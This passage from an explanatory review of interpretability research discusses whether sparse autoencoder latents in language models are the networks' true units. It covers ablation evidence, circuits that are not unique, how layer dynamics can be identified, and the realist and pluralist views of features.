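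In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting single-word latents lowered the word's score significantly more than deleting the controls did. The effect on the score was larger in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, for example, the average change in score was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Deletions in early layers did more to disturb the layers that followed.

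Many of the effects were small. Just over half of the latents tested corresponded to common nouns, and deleting one of these latents changed the word's score by an average of −0.063, which lowers the word's odds by about 6%. Only 13% of them changed the score by more than 0.1. The average change was much larger for numbers, at −0.522.

Some of the effect may also come from arithmetic alone. If an atom points in the direction that the last layer uses to score a word, subtracting it near the end of the network lowers that score, whether or not the network uses the atom as a unit. Cho and colleagues partly addressed this by using controls that matched word embeddings equally well. The single-word latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine cases they tested.

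They also checked whether a word kept its rank after the deletion among the tokens favoured at that layer. With the Llama Scope SAEs, 96–98% of words stayed within twice their previous rank (with some allowance for words near the top), so other latents apparently made up for the loss. With the Gemma Scope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models, only 62–71% did. The models themselves may account for this difference, since the main results for Llama Scope come from Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and those for Gemma Scope come from Gemma models, although the abstract describes it as a difference between SAEs on the same base model.

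For a fairer comparison, the table gives results for the Gemma Scope SAEs and a set of BatchTopK SAEs on the same model.

| Model | SAE | Layers with a significant effect | Words that kept their rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |

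The results from the two SAEs agree closely on the first model but not on the second, Gemma-3-1B. If both SAEs had recovered the same unit for each word, deleting it should have had the same effect. The disagreement therefore suggests that at least one set of atoms does not consist of the model's own units. Cho and colleagues advise analysts to repeat their causal tests whenever they switch to another kind of SAE.

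### Several mechanisms can pass the same test

Interventions also have a uniqueness problem. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for some behaviour, but Méloux and colleagues (2025) argued that more than one circuit can account for the same behaviour.

Suppose two neurons both take the value 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is active. Either neuron alone reproduces the behaviour, so there are two equally small circuits. If we look for single components whose deletion changes the output, we find none, because each neuron can replace the other. Similarly, when a word keeps its rank after a component is deleted, another component may be acting as a backup.

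A unique circuit may still have more than one interpretation. If inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) gives the same result as the product ab and as the smaller of a and b. When both inputs are 0.5, the three rules give 0, 0.25 and 0.5, but an analyst who tests only zeros and ones cannot tell them apart. Joshi, Reizinger and colleagues similarly note that deleting a circuit shows that it affects behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that it is the only possible location for the mechanism.

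### Identifying how layers transform activations

One response is to look for something identifiable in the step from one layer to the next instead of in the activations of a single layer. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, choose a list of N functions of the activation, Ψ(x), and fit a linear model of how a layer changes them:

Ψ(x_next) ≈ AΨ(x) + Bu

Here u is the layer's attention output, which brings in information from other tokens. The eigenvalues of the matrix A describe how patterns grow, shrink or rotate from one layer to the next. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9, for example, keeps 90% of its strength.

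The eigenvalues do not depend on how we mix the chosen functions. If we replace Ψ with TΨ for any invertible matrix T, then A becomes TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen prove that the error in estimating the eigenvalues from M samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. The main condition is that the chosen functions are closed under the layer's operation, meaning that each function, evaluated at the next activation, is a combination of the chosen functions evaluated at the current one. The attention outputs must also vary enough.

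The theorem identifies eigenvalues that depend on both the model and a chosen set of functions, so a different set can give different eigenvalues. Identifying these eigenvalues is also much weaker than identifying a dictionary. In the earlier example of an object with position p and colour c, the codes (p, c) and (2p + c, p + 2c) would give exactly the same eigenvalues. The guarantee is possible because the eigenvalues don't depend on the linear mixing that sparsity is supposed to remove. If all the eigenvalues are different, the eigenvectors also identify particular patterns, called modes. A layer only rescales these patterns, and they need not be sparse or easy to interpret.

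Dhor and Chen fitted the model to two separate halves of their data and compared the eigenvalues. As the sample grew, the difference shrank at nearly the predicted rate for Qwen3-8B (an exponent of −0.506 against a predicted −0.5), but more slowly for GPT-2 (−0.286) and Gemma-2-2B (−0.329). These tests measure whether the estimates agree with each other, not whether they are correct. The condition on the chosen functions holds only approximately in practice, which can introduce an error that more data will not remove. The attention output also depends partly on the activation itself, and correcting for this changed the eigenvalues by five to nine times the difference between the two halves.

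Dhor and Chen also tested the modes on a well-studied task, in which GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Deleting eight modes removed 25% of the model's preference for the right name. Deleting eight principal components removed 60%, and deleting random directions never removed more than 7%. The 16 modes most relevant to the task were also unstable, with a median agreement of 0.290 between independent samples. Dhor and Chen conclude that being identifiable is different from being interpretable.

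They also claim that their theory explains why SAEs learn different features in different runs. The SAE loss does not require the features to be closed under the next layer's operation, so their theorem does not apply, and they infer that the variability comes from the objective itself. This does not follow. Their condition is sufficient for identifying eigenvalues, but they have not shown that it is necessary for identifying atoms. For example, the French and German atoms above are unique whatever the next layer does.

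### Does a model have one true set of units?

On the realist view, SAE atoms are, or approximate, the units with which the network computes. Early work at Anthropic by Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024) made this view attractive. The latter extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The best argument for the view is that deleting an atom lowers the score of the word it appears to represent, even though the SAE receives only activations and no information about what later layers do with them. That would be a strange coincidence if the atoms were arbitrary. Bal's good SAE also shows that the method can work when the network has sparse features.

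But this argument shows only that many atoms lie close to directions that matter, as the French atom did, which is a weaker claim than realism. A realist about a whole dictionary also has to explain why two SAEs for the same model can differ in which words have a necessary feature.

Other researchers hold that identifiability is necessary but not sufficient. If two dictionaries fit equally well but divide the activations differently, which one gets called "the model's features" depends on the random seed. This argument is convincing for claims about a complete set of features, but less so for a claim about one direction, because someone can show that adding a vector makes a model refuse requests without knowing whether any dictionary is unique. Joshi, Reizinger and colleagues avoid the difficulty by asking whether the evidence determines the specific quantity being studied, such as the effect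 of that vector. They regard identifiability as a matter of what one can reliably recover, not of which entities exist.

Pluralists deny that there is one correct set of units and judge each description by its use. They can point out that larger dictionaries keep dividing features more finely, and that an engineer may describe one electrical circuit at several levels of detail. Practical successes that required no proof of uniqueness also support them. Joshi, Reizinger and colleagues mention that concepts extracted from a chess program improved the play of grandmasters, and that researchers can induce refusal with a single vector. However, a description that succeeds on one set of prompts may fail on another, and proponents of the causal view are partly trying to specify when success will carry over. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's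 open problems.

Pluralism still leaves room for mistakes about any particular atom. Whether to have one atom for contracts or separate ones for leases and loans may depend on the analyst's purpose. Whether deleting a given atom changes the model's output does not. A reasonable compromise is to let the wording depend on the evidence:

| Statement about the contract atom | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
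| "This latent detects contracts" | It fires on new contracts, including unusual ones, and seldom on other texts |
| "This direction affects what the model writes about contracts" | Deleting or adding it has a larger effect than comparable directions do, on new prompts as well |
| "The model has a variable for contracts" | Swapping it for a similar atom, such as one for official letters, changes the output in the expected way, and other SAEs give the same result |
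| "These atoms are the model's features" | All four premises hold for the whole dictionary |

Most published descriptions of SAE latents support the first statement at best. The studies of single-word latents support the second for many words, though the effects are often small. Nobody has yet established the last statement for a language model.
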